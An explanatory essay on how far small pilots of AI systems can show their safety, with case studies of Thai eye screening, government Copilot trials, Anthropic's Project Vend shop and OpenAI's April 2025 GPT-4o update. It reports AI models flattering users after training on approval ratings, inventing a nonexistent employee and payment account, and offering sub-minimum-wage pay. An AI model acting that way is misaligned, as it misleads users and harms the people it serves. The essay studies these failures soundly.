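# What small deployment pilots can and cannot reveal about an AI system's risks

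## What a pilot is, and what a quiet pilot is taken to prove

A pilot is a time-limited use of an AI system by a limited group of people, in real work or real life, before someone decides whether to deploy it more widely (the rollout). A ministry might give a writing assistant to a few hundred officials for a quarter. A hospital might let one department draft its discharge letters with a language model. Organisations run pilots to learn whether a tool works, whether people take to it and what goes wrong. When little goes wrong, they often cite the quiet pilot as part of the case for giving the system to everybody. But a harmless system is only one of several possible reasons for a quiet pilot.

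### Pilots and their relatives

People use the word "pilot" loosely. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies use AI, defines it almost circularly in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), as a use "deployed in a limited test or pilot capacity". *The Multiple Purposes of Policy Piloting and Their Consequences* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) describes a pilot as a policy put into practice in limited places for a limited time. It also cites a 2003 British Cabinet Office review, which found that "many pilots aren't pilots" by a stricter standard that requires rigorous early evaluation while the policy is still open to change.

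Several other ways of trying out a system sit close to the pilot, and organisations sometimes call them pilots as well.

- A laboratory evaluation gives the system set tasks outside anyone's real work. The US standards agency NIST did this in its ARIA programme, which Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe: 51 adversarial testers and 19 ordinary ones tried seven applications on stand-in scenarios such as planning meals and trips. NIST called it a pilot evaluation, but the thing on trial was largely the evaluation method.
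- An A/B test gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen users at the same time and compares what they do. A shop might show half its customers a chatbot and half the old search box, then count completed orders.
- A randomised trial assigns people or sites by lot to receive the system or go without, and compares how they fare. The English telehealth trial that Ettelt and colleagues studied did this with over 6,000 participants, grouped by family doctor's practice.
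- A silent trial, also called shadow mode, runs the system on live cases and hides its output from those who decide. A hospital might log a sepsis alarm's warnings where no nurse sees them, and check them later against what happened to the patients.
- A staged rollout widens use in steps, each conditional on the results of the last. The evaluation specialist Philip Davies described a version of it, "phased implementation pilots", at a seminar recorded in the Policy Innovation Research Unit's *Policy Pilots and Evaluation* (2013).

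The categories overlap, and the telehealth programme was both a pilot and a randomised trial. Unlike a laboratory test, an ordinary pilot has real consequences. Ho and colleagues point out that a benchmark can establish that a model scores well on diagnostic questions, but not whether a hospital that adopts it misdiagnoses fewer people. However, an ordinary pilot lacks a comparison group, meaning similar people without the system over the same period. If three officials in a pilot make bad decisions, nobody can tell whether the assistant led them there or whether three officials in any such group would have done the same.

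### What pilots are for

Ettelt and colleagues examined three large programmes in English health and social care from the mid-2000s, using 31 interviews and more than 50 policy documents. They distinguish four purposes a pilot can serve. It can be an experiment, run because nobody yet knows whether the policy works. It can be early implementation, the first stage of a national change. It can be a demonstration, for which the government picks the most capable or promising places to show the rest how to proceed. Or it can be a way to learn how to operate the policy. Each of the three programmes served more than one of these purposes, and the mix shifted over time.

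One of them, the Individual Budgets pilots, gave people in social care money to buy their own services. Thirteen local authorities took part, and evaluators assigned users at random to a budget or to the usual services. Less than a year into the pilots, a new minister announced that individual budgets would become national policy. The trial continued, but the decision had been made without its result, and local staff had to explain to the control group why they were still withholding something the government had already endorsed. In another programme, a set of schemes to keep older people out of hospital, officials began to demand that outcomes be measured only after it was too late to choose control groups, so the evaluators had to improvise a comparison from a national household survey.

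Of the purposes a pilot can serve, demonstration gives the least support to a claim about safety. Ettelt and colleagues compare it to "the expert chef doing a cooking demonstration". When the chef's dish comes out well, the audience learns that the recipe can work, but not how many of them will burn themselves trying it at home. A capable site has staff who notice wrong answers before anyone acts on them, managers with time to fix problems, and strong reasons to want the pilot to succeed. Harm under such favorable conditions would be alarming, but one would expect to see no harm there even from a system that does damage elsewhere.

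Findings about social policy under Tony Blair may not fully apply to chatbots, because an assistant is easier to switch off than a welfare reform and a department has less pride invested in it. But Ettelt and colleagues deliberately chose programmes with more extensive independent evaluation than most. If purposes blurred in those programmes, they probably blur at least as much in an AI pilot that nobody outside the organisation evaluates.

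A rollout can follow a pilot quickly. In 2025 the FDA, the US regulator of food and medicines, announced that it had completed its first generative AI pilot for scientific reviewers. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, said he was "blown away by the success" and, in the same announcement, set 30 June as the date for use across all the agency's centres. Pharmaphorum's *FDA announces generative AI pilot and rapid rollout plans* remarked on how little information came with the announcement. Makary's argument was about scientists' time, not harm, so the case illustrates how fast a rollout can follow, but not the inference that a quiet pilot shows a system is safe.

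### How common pilots are

US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI use cases for 2025. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* has 1,479 in pre-deployment, 1,040 deployed, 440 in pilot and 314 retired, which leaves 338 with no stage listed. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts deployed and piloted cases together at 1,818. That is exactly 338 more than the two categories add up to, so the official total seems to include the cases with no stage. If it does, there are between 440 and 778 pilots. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, puts the share of cases in pilot or pre-deployment at nearly 60% of those with a known stage.

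Counting by agency gives a similar impression. Ho and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy ICF in which 41% of federal agencies were running small AI pilots, 16% were scaling up and 8% were seeing results from mature programmes. Wide deployment is also common, at least for general chatbots. An OMB official quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* said more than three quarters of large agencies had given one to at least 10,000 employees.

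Figures from elsewhere are more limited. The National Audit Office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* reports that 70% of the British public bodies that answered a survey in autumn 2023 were piloting or planning AI, but that survey is now three years old. New Zealand's count is recent but does not separate out pilots. The Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* lists 545 uses in 59 organisations, 167 of them operational.

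### A thousand users, three months, no serious harm

Suppose a large public service gives 1,000 of its staff an AI assistant for three months. They use it for letters, summaries and questions about the rules. Nobody reports a serious harm, and managers propose rolling it out to 500,000 people.

Exposure is the number of occasions on which a harm could have occurred, and it means little without a stated unit. This pilot had 1,000 users, or 3,000 user-months. If each user asked the assistant ten questions a day over 65 working days, it also had 650,000 uses. The right unit depends on the harm. A wrong answer about someone's entitlement can happen at any use, so the relevant figure is 650,000. Loss of skill through reliance on the assistant builds up in a person over months, so the relevant figure is 1,000 people, each observed for a short time. For a fault that exposes the whole organisation's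 files at once, the figure is in effect one, because the pilot covered one organisation.

The harm rate is the probability of a defined harm per unit of exposure. The detection rate is the share of harms that someone also recognises and records. Together they fix how many reports to expect:

expected reports = exposure × harm rate × detection rate

Suppose the assistant causes a certain harm once in every 1,000 user-months, and staff recognise one case in three. The pilot should then produce three harms and one report, so it could easily produce no reports by chance. At the same rates, 500,000 people would suffer 1,500 such harms every three months and report 500 of them. If the new users work with the assistant as much as the pilot users did, the rollout will match the pilot's total use in about one hour of an ordinary working day.

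### The argument in five premises

"The pilot saw no serious harm, so the rollout is safe" sounds like one step. Written out, it needs five premises.

1. The harm would have occurred within the pilot's exposure. A frequent problem had plenty of chances to appear in 3,000 user-months, while a rare one may have had none, so a record of zero puts a ceiling on the harm rate without bringing it down to zero. The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) recommends starting with small, clearly defined, low-risk uses. That is sensible, and it also keeps the pilot away from the work in which serious harm is likeliest.

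2. Someone would have recognised it. This takes a person who is looking, and permission to look. Ho and colleagues describe an AI company whose licence terms would have barred a law school from any "test or review" of the product; the school had the clause removed at the last minute. In American government a pilot can also mean lighter scrutiny. In a 2025 memorandum OMB exempted pilots from the minimum safeguards it requires for high-impact uses, among them testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. The exemption has conditions: the pilot must be limited in scale and duration, a senior official must certify it, and the agency must still apply the safeguards "where practicable". How closely anyone watches such a pilot depends a good deal on that last phrase.

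3. The participants resemble later users. The same memorandum asks agencies to let people opt in and out of a pilot where possible. That is fair to the people concerned, and it fills the pilot with those who wanted to be there. The other 499,000 will include people who did not ask for the assistant, have had less help with it, or do different work.

4. The period was long enough, and the system stayed the same. Three months may be too short for a harm that builds slowly. And the assistant that half a million people receive next year may run on another model. AI moves so quickly, Brookings warns, that a pilot's system may be obsolete or superseded before it reaches scale.

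5. Growth adds no new harms. Some trouble arises only when many people use a system at once, or when its output begins to affect colleagues who never took part. The National Audit Office treats scaling as a subject apart from piloting, with its own questions for auditors. One is whether the organisation has considered the effects on surrounding work that the pilot may not have touched.

The five premises are separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. Perfect record-keeping would not make the volunteers typical, and a pilot of 50,000 people would still miss a harm that takes two years to develop. Even if all five premises held, they would support only an estimate that the harm rate is below some level, not a conclusion that the rollout is completely safe. Somebody would still have to decide whether that level is acceptable for 500,000 people, and whether it is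 higher or lower than the baseline rate, which is how often the same mistakes happen without the assistant.

Managers often weigh a quiet pilot together with other evidence. Those in the example also have the vendor's test results, perhaps the experience of other organisations with the same product, and their own sense of how risky letters and summaries are. That evidence was available before the pilot started, so the question is what the person who signs off the 500,000 accounts can justifiably believe about the assistant's harms after three quiet months that they could not before.

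## What a small pilot finds well

Most pilots end with a list of complaints, and those complaints are usually better evidence about the system's risks than the fact that nobody reported other harms.

### Why a failure counts for more than its absence

Suppose one of the 1,000 staff in the example asks the assistant about housing support, and it quotes a regulation that parliament repealed two years ago. A colleague asks the same question and gets the same answer. The organisation now knows that its assistant can present repealed law as current. It would be just as sure of this if the pilot had included only ten users, or only enthusiasts.

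A single real instance is enough to show that a system can fail in a certain way. Even a thousand good answers cannot prove that it never fails that way, because that claim covers every question anyone will ever ask it. Those answers are strong evidence against a frequent fault but hardly any evidence against a rare one.

It matters that the colleague got the same answer, because a single report may come from a misread screen, a dropped connection or the wrong document pasted in. A language model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so testers may have to ask the same question twenty times. If three of the twenty answers give the repealed rule, they have reproduced the failure. An incident in the logs that testers can't reproduce still happened, but they don't know what triggered it, so they can't check whether a repair has worked.

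Small pilots are good at finding frequent faults, a poor fit with the way people work, and uses that nobody planned.

### Frequent faults: eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand aimed to screen 60% of its diabetic patients every year, but it had only 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and getting a result could take up to ten weeks. Google Health's deep-learning system detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

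*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses in 11 Thai clinics used the system. The researchers watched the nurses at work and interviewed them. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes eight months of regular visits, alongside a separate study of the system's performance. The patients had agreed to close observation and medical supervision.

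The system rejected a large share of the photographs. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain standard, but the nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (Wong, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) reports that 21% of images were rejected and that human readers found those images acceptable. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) gives a range of 8% to 39%, which may reflect differences between clinics.

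A patient whose image failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, sometimes when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet added delays, because the system had to upload every image for processing. One nurse told the researchers that people had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

The laboratory result did not reveal these problems because it did not cover photographs taken in a dim room by a nurse in a hurry. The system could read eye images accurately in Thailand. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it on 7,651 patients in the national screening programme and measured 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease, with specialists checking each image as a safeguard. The problems came from the lighting, the internet connection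 and a rule that patients with unreadable photographs had to make a second journey. Beede's team changed that rule during the study so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone referred the patient.

The fault that the pilot in eleven clinics exposed in Google's product also affected other products. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of eye-screening systems in clinical use, reports that between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable in several studies. In another study, the software could not grade 36% of images, while an ophthalmologist could not grade 16%.

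### Poor fit with the work: Copilot at the Australian Treasury

In May 2024 the Australian Treasury gave 218 staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs, for a 14-week trial. The Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) draws on surveys, focus groups, case studies and a log of problems.

Installation went smoothly, but people used Copilot less than the organisers had expected. At the end, 22% of survey respondents said they had used it four or five times a week or more, and most said two or three times a week or less. Among the 100 people whose answers the evaluators could match before and after, none had started out negative about using Copilot at the Treasury, but 21% were negative by the end.

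This was partly because Copilot did not suit the way Treasury staff work. They tend to have several programs open at once, but Copilot could not work across Word, Outlook and PowerPoint. It also had trouble with PDFs and with large numbers of files. The evaluators think the Treasury's security settings caused much of this. Some participants caught Copilot inventing content, and some found that correcting a draft took longer than writing one. Others did not know whether to tell their managers that Copilot had helped with a briefing, because no guidance existed.

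Staff also got little training, only an introductory session and a basic online module. Forty-two participants had volunteered as "champions" to help their colleagues, but many of them did little. A Microsoft representative told the project team that a person may need up to 12 weeks to learn to use the product well, so some participants would have been becoming proficient just as the trial ended.

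A pilot can find practical problems without a control group or a large sample. Participants persistently asked for training tailored to their jobs, including in focus groups of four to eight people. The wider government trial, whose evaluation drew on more than 2,000 participants from over 50 agencies, found similar problems. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency reported difficulties combining Copilot with JAWS, a screen reader for blind people, and with Janusseal, which staff use to label sensitive documents. It also warned that Copilot may magnify poor data security.

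However, the low use that the Treasury found made its trial a weaker test for rare events. If all 218 people had used Copilot three times a week, the trial would have included about 9,000 uses. If they had each used it ten times every working day, it would have included about 150,000.

### Uses that nobody planned

The Treasury's evaluators had described four kinds of use for Copilot in advance: drafting structured content, managing knowledge, handling routine tasks and synthesising information. Staff then found purposes the evaluators had not thought of. Someone with ADHD or autism used it to get past procrastination. An anxious manager used it to check the wording of instructions privately. Part-time staff read its summaries to catch up on meetings they had missed.

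The evaluators count these as unintended benefits, which seems right. But an unplanned use can also carry a risk that nobody has assessed. For example, someone who was absent from the meeting may have nothing to compare the summary with, so they may not spot a mistake that an attendee could.

Even a handful of users can reveal that beginners and experts want different products, as the developers of a fetal ultrasound assistant learned from a few sessions. Wong and colleagues tried the tool at a Copenhagen hospital with two volunteer patients, six medical students (two of whom worked without its guidance), an obstetrician and a sonographer. The tool indicated whether an image showed one of the standard views that doctors need. The students who had its help moved the probe around blindly until the tool indicated that they had found a view, and three of them asked for directions on where to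 move the probe. The obstetrician instead saved promising images during the scan and went through the tool's assessments afterwards to choose the best.

A more unusual pilot took place in 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the office messaging system.

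An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube. More orders for metal followed, and the model quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, so it sold some at a loss. Customers talked it into discounts and sometimes into giving things away. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off even though they were nearly its only customers. When one of them pointed this out, the model announced an end to discount codes, but it was issuing them again within days. For a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

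Between 31 March and 1 April, the model reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what triggered this. By contrast, anyone with a Slack account could reproduce the discount failure, so Anthropic could work on it and check whether the changes helped.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the company switched to Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, showed the model what each item had cost, gave it a web browser and a system for tracking customers, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counts this check among the most effective changes. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

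A second model, acting as chief executive, was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the model approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the business may have started making money despite this model's decisions.

New failures also appeared. Both models were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well under California's minimum wage. It also declared an employee the real chief executive after accepting an unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted.

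Those models are now more than a year old, and their successors may well handle onions better, but the method is less dated. Andon Labs already had a simulated vending business for testing models, but its designers would probably not have thought to include onion futures. Anthropic's employees were also unusually good at finding faults, because they tried to make the shop misbehave as soon as they could. After some months the novelty wore off and they probed it less, so Anthropic gave a version to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found ways to get things for free. A pilot may therefore turn up fewer problems over time because its users have settled into a routine and stopped trying new things.

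### Would the faults have come out anyway?

A pilot can reveal common faults while few patients are affected. These are the faults that least need a pilot, since nurses would notice in the first week of a national rollout if a system rejected a fifth of all photographs. But by then far more patients would be involved. Reaching 60% of Thailand's 4.5 million diabetic patients would mean screening 2.7 million people a year. If the system failed to grade one in five of them and sent them all to a specialist, each of the country's 200 specialists would receive about 2,700 extra patients a year. Beede's team was working in only 11 clinics and could change the rule while the study was still running.

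Wong and colleagues make the general case for testing early in clinics, where ethics permit: "If things should fail, they should fail early." The benefit of failing early depends on someone being free to act on what the pilot finds. In the English social care pilots, the minister announced the national policy before the trial had finished, so an early discovery would have been much less useful.

Some of the problems a pilot finds could be found before it starts. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020) argues that nurses and patients in the Thai clinics could have helped to prevent the failures if the developers had studied the clinics' routines before deployment. This is hard to dispute for the lighting and internet problems, since a visitor with a camera and a laptop could have found both in a day. A silent trial could have counted the rejected images without sending anyone on a second journey.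 Neither check would have shown how nurses respond when the software rejects an image that looks fine to them. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted. Developers should therefore do the simpler checks first and use the pilot to look for the remaining problems.

### A list of failures, and rates for a few of them

A count of failures gives a usable rate only when the failure is common. Suppose a pilot processes 1,000 photographs, one per patient, and the system rejects 210 of them. If the photographs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rejection rate is about 18% to 24%. That range is narrow enough to plan how many specialists the programme needs.

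Now suppose the system also misses serious disease in two of the 1,000. The same calculation puts the rate of that error between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 140, or between 650 and 19,500 missed cases a year among 2.7 million patients. The pilot shows that the error happens, but the health ministry cannot tell from it whether the problem is small or large.

Even the rejection rate is less certain than it looks, because photographs from one clinic share its lighting and camera. If rejections really ranged from 8% to 39% between the Thai clinics, the average would be a poor forecast for a twelfth clinic. For some failures, there is no rate to calculate. The AI agent's claim to be a person in a blue blazer came up in one episode in one shop, and Anthropic explicitly declined to predict from it how often other agents would do something similar. It could still add the episode to the list of things to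 watch for.

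## Satisfaction, uptake and time saved as evidence of safety

Organisations that pilot an AI office assistant often report mainly the share of users who were satisfied, the share who used it each week and the minutes a day users think they saved. A manager who reads that 72% of users were satisfied may conclude that the pilot went well, and may then easily assume that the assistant did no harm.

### When a proxy can stand in for a harm

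A proxy measure is something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome of interest. Drug researchers have long used proxies, which they call surrogate endpoints. A trial of a blood-pressure drug can finish in months if researchers measure blood pressure, but it may take years if they wait for strokes. Blood pressure is a good surrogate because many trials, with several kinds of drug, have shown that people whose pressure comes down have fewer strokes.

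Suppression of extra heartbeats turned out to be a bad surrogate measure for survival. After a heart attack, patients who often have extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting this to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared such drugs with a placebo. Only patients whose extra beats had been suppressed by a drug in an initial test entered the main comparison, so by the surrogate measure the treatment had already worked in all of them. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to the matching placebo.

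The extra beats predicted death in untreated patients, but the drugs also caused fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which a count of extra beats did not capture. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out the general requirement that a surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, and that a correlation with the outcome is not enough.

In an AI pilot, a proxy such as user satisfaction supports a safety claim only if someone has shown that the harm is rarer when this kind of system scores well on that proxy with this kind of user.

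Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that an assistant does serious damage, and then finds that 80% of users in the pilot are satisfied. If 70% of harmless assistants and 60% of damaging ones would score that well, the manager should lower the 10% to about 9%. If 80% of damaging ones would score that well instead, the manager should raise it to about 11%. The manager cannot learn from the pilot which case applies.

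### Why people may like a harmful assistant

User satisfaction can be misleading evidence of safety partly because people like to hear that they are right. A sycophantic model flatters its users and agrees with them whether or not they deserve it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants in two studies, one with hypothetical conversations and one with live ones, rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers. These answers also made people less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on the model. Using quality ratings to choose between models in a pilot would have favoured the more harmful one.

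Another reason is that users can only mark down the errors they notice. The official in the earlier example asks about housing support and gets a regulation that parliament has repealed. The answer arrives quickly, is clearly written and seems to settle the question. An official who knew the current law would rate it badly, but probably wouldn't have asked. Ratings are therefore less reliable when users depend on the assistant for the answer than when they already know it.

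Finally, the harm may fall on people who don't fill in the staff survey, such as a family that loses its housing support because of the repealed regulation. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies how data and AI affect society, gives an example from social work in *Measuring up* (2026). Social workers thought that AI transcription could improve the speed and quality of their work, but they differed widely in how long they spent checking the transcripts. Some managers implied that they might use any time saved to give social workers more cases. Parker warns that this could mean more stress and less time to make sure the work is safe. Families could therefore be worse off even if the transcription did save time.

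### Three British evaluations of Copilot

In autumn 2024 the British government began a large trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the Australian Treasury had already tested. The trial led to three evaluations, one covering 12 organisations and two covering one department each. Both departments also took part in the wider trial, so the three sets of results are not independent.

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) describes a pilot with 1,000 licences that ran from October to December 2024. The evaluators asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November, recording each task they used Copilot for, how long it took, how long it would have taken without Copilot and how satisfied they were. They obtained 300 usable diaries, which the department counts as a response rate of 32%.

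Of those 300 people, 72% were satisfied or very satisfied overall, fewer than 1% were dissatisfied and 19% left the question blank. That is about 215 satisfied people among 1,000 licence holders. The others may have been just as pleased, or they may have lost interest. According to Microsoft's usage data, about 64% of licence holders used Copilot in a typical week, and the average user took 72 actions over the whole pilot, or just over one per working day.

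The evaluators found no evidence that the time people saved had made the department more productive, and colleagues without a licence had not noticed any improvement. Productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and the evaluators collected little data on it, so they may have missed an improvement. Still, because user satisfaction and time savings could not establish higher productivity, they are weak evidence of safety, which is further from what the diaries measured.

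The department also checked the diaries against observed work, which few pilots do. Eleven people did invented tasks while a researcher watched, some with Copilot and some without, and a second analyst marked the results without knowing which came from Copilot users. Copilot users summarised reports in 13 minutes instead of 42, and more accurately. But they took 25 minutes instead of 21 to analyse data, and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.7 for people without Copilot. In the diaries, however, users had reported that Copilot saved them more than half an hour each time they analysed data, and they were satisfied with at least 74% of those uses.

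The gap in accuracy was widest for presentation slides, which scored 1.5 out of 5 with Copilot and 5 without it. Slides also had the lowest satisfaction of any use in the diaries, at 54%, so users had noticed some of the problems. Only three people with Copilot and three without did the data and slide tasks, so differences in skill could explain much of the gap in their results. The department rightly advises caution, but it also concludes that the observed sessions showed trends similar to those in the diaries, which is hard to reconcile with the results for data analysis and slides.

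Another problem with treating time saved as a sign of safety is that people also save time when they skip a check and send out an error it would have caught. For 51% of the emails and 48% of the meeting notes in the diaries, respondents said they had spent less time checking the work than they would have without Copilot. Copilot's drafts may have needed less checking, but the time saved doesn't show whether they did.

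The diary asked directly about one harm, whether the respondent had encountered "false or misleading information presented as fact". Of the respondents, 22% said yes, 43% said no, 11% were unsure, 22% did not answer and 3% had not used Copilot. The department says it cannot tell whether people left the question blank because they could not identify false information, could not remember or did not want to answer.

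The same doubt applies to the people who answered no, since some may have received only correct answers and others may have believed wrong ones. In interviews, people who used Copilot for little more than polishing emails tended to report few inaccuracies. Some users worried that they might not spot inaccuracies, and some said they did not check everything. Among respondents who gave a definite answer, about a third said they had seen false information. Because this figure counts people rather than answers, estimating a harm rate from it would require knowing how many errors each person encountered, what share of errors people noticed, and what the errors led to.

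The wider trial was much larger and collected less information about errors. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes three months in which 20,000 government employees had Copilot licences. Near the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey. They estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

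The evaluators calculated the 26 minutes from bands that respondents chose, using the middle of each band and counting anything over an hour as 60 minutes. The lowest band was "none or less than 5 minutes", so respondents could not report that Copilot had slowed them down. If half the users had saved 20 minutes a day and the other half had lost 20, the true average would be zero, but this kind of survey would show a saving of about ten minutes. In the Business and Trade diaries, which allowed for lost time, users lost about 0.6 hours on average each time they used Copilot for scheduling, once the evaluators had counted unused results and unnecessary extra work.

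The survey covered familiarity with AI, usage, effectiveness, time saved, feelings about losing Copilot and demographics. The topics did not include errors or their consequences. Participants raised these in free-text comments and in five focus groups. Some respondents worried about incorrect information and about depending on AI for critical thinking. A human resources specialist was concerned about mistakes in grievance cases and performance evaluations. Microsoft's description of the trial as a "user perception study" is fair.

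The third evaluation, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026), had a comparison group. It covers 3,549 staff who had Copilot between October 2024 and March 2025. The evaluators surveyed 1,716 of them and 2,535 colleagues without a licence, whom they selected to give a similar mix of grades and business areas. They then used regression, a statistical method that adjusts for known differences between groups, to estimate how much of the difference between the two groups' answers was due to Copilot.

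The headline result is a saving of 19 minutes a day. The unadjusted figure was 10 minutes, and adjusting for grade, gender, age, job and health raised it only to 11 or 12. It rose to 19 when the evaluators adjusted for interest in AI. They suggest that enthusiasts may spend longer on tasks such as searching or polishing emails even without Copilot, which would hide part of its benefit. This is possible, but the evaluators measured interest by asking people, after months of using Copilot, to recall how keen they had been before the trial. The department acknowledges that the experience may have influenced their answers.

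The department's 19 minutes cannot be compared with the 26 minutes from the wider trial either. The department estimated savings separately for eight tasks, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching. Those estimates average 19 minutes, so the figure seems to describe the saving on a typical task rather than over a whole day. The department also counted each band of time saved at its lower end, while the Government Digital Service used the middle.

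The department acknowledges other limits. It did not assign licences at random, had no pre-trial survey and relied on self-reports. It even measured "quality of work" by how satisfied people were with their own output. Enthusiasm for the trial or a wish to keep Copilot may have made some answers more favourable.

A comparison group makes an estimate of time saved more credible, but time saved still doesn't measure harm. In the summer of 2024, before the trial began, the department wrote down how it expected Copilot to work and what could go wrong, including over-reliance on Copilot and inappropriate decisions where people didn't check its output sufficiently. It then planned eleven statistical tests covering overall time savings, job satisfaction, quality of work and time on the eight tasks, but none of them measured either of those risks.

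| Evaluation | Harms it looked for | Harms it did not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Department for Business and Trade | False information that users noticed; time lost; inaccurate work in 11 observed sessions; breaches of the rules on acceptable use; effects on colleagues | Errors that users missed; harm to the public; long-term effects such as loss of skill |
| Government Digital Service | None among the survey topics; users raised accuracy, sensitive data and dependence on AI themselves | Error rates; time lost; harm to the public |
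| Department for Work and Pensions | Inaccurate meeting notes, as users judged them; lower job satisfaction or poorer work, as staff rated them | Errors that users missed; over-reliance; bad decisions; harm to benefit claimants |

The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, gave Copilot to central office staff in its trial but not to frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres. The trial therefore left out the people whose mistakes would most directly affect claimants. Of the staff who had Copilot, 95% were satisfied with its performance, but their satisfaction is not evidence of how it would affect a claimant's case.

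### GPT-4o in April 2025

The departments had little reason to think that Copilot was doing serious harm while users praised it. OpenAI has described a case in which a user test did give a misleading result. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said this behaviour can raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

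*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update got past the company's checks. OpenAI had tested it on questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and run safety tests focused mostly on malicious users. Its experts had also spent time talking to the model. Finally, it ran an A/B test with a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

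The new model generally did well on the question sets, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts, however, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company's pre-launch checks did not include a test for it.

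OpenAI released the model because its numbers were good, despite a few experts' unease, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

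OpenAI's A/B test had the comparison group that an ordinary pilot lacks, but it measured how much people liked the new model, not whether the model was safe. A test with a hundred times as many users would only have measured their preference more precisely.

OpenAI had also trained the model on the same kind of feedback it used to evaluate the model. In this kind of training, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn approval will probably do well in a test of approval, whether it has become more helpful or just more agreeable. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy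 in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI did not say how many people the update harmed, or how badly. It was right to listen to users, since their feedback was among the signals it was monitoring when it recognised the problem over the weekend, but it was wrong to treat their approval as evidence about something they had not been asked. OpenAI has since promised to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

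### What these measures are good for

A reasonable defence of satisfaction surveys is that they were mostly meant to measure something other than safety. The Government Digital Service set out to learn what value an assistant would bring, and it defined value as efficiency, task completion and user satisfaction. Asking users is a sensible way to learn about some of this, and an assistant that staff refuse to use wastes money even if it is safe. The defence is weaker for the Department for Business and Trade, which said it wanted to understand Copilot's risks as well as its benefits, although it did ask about false information and watch people work.

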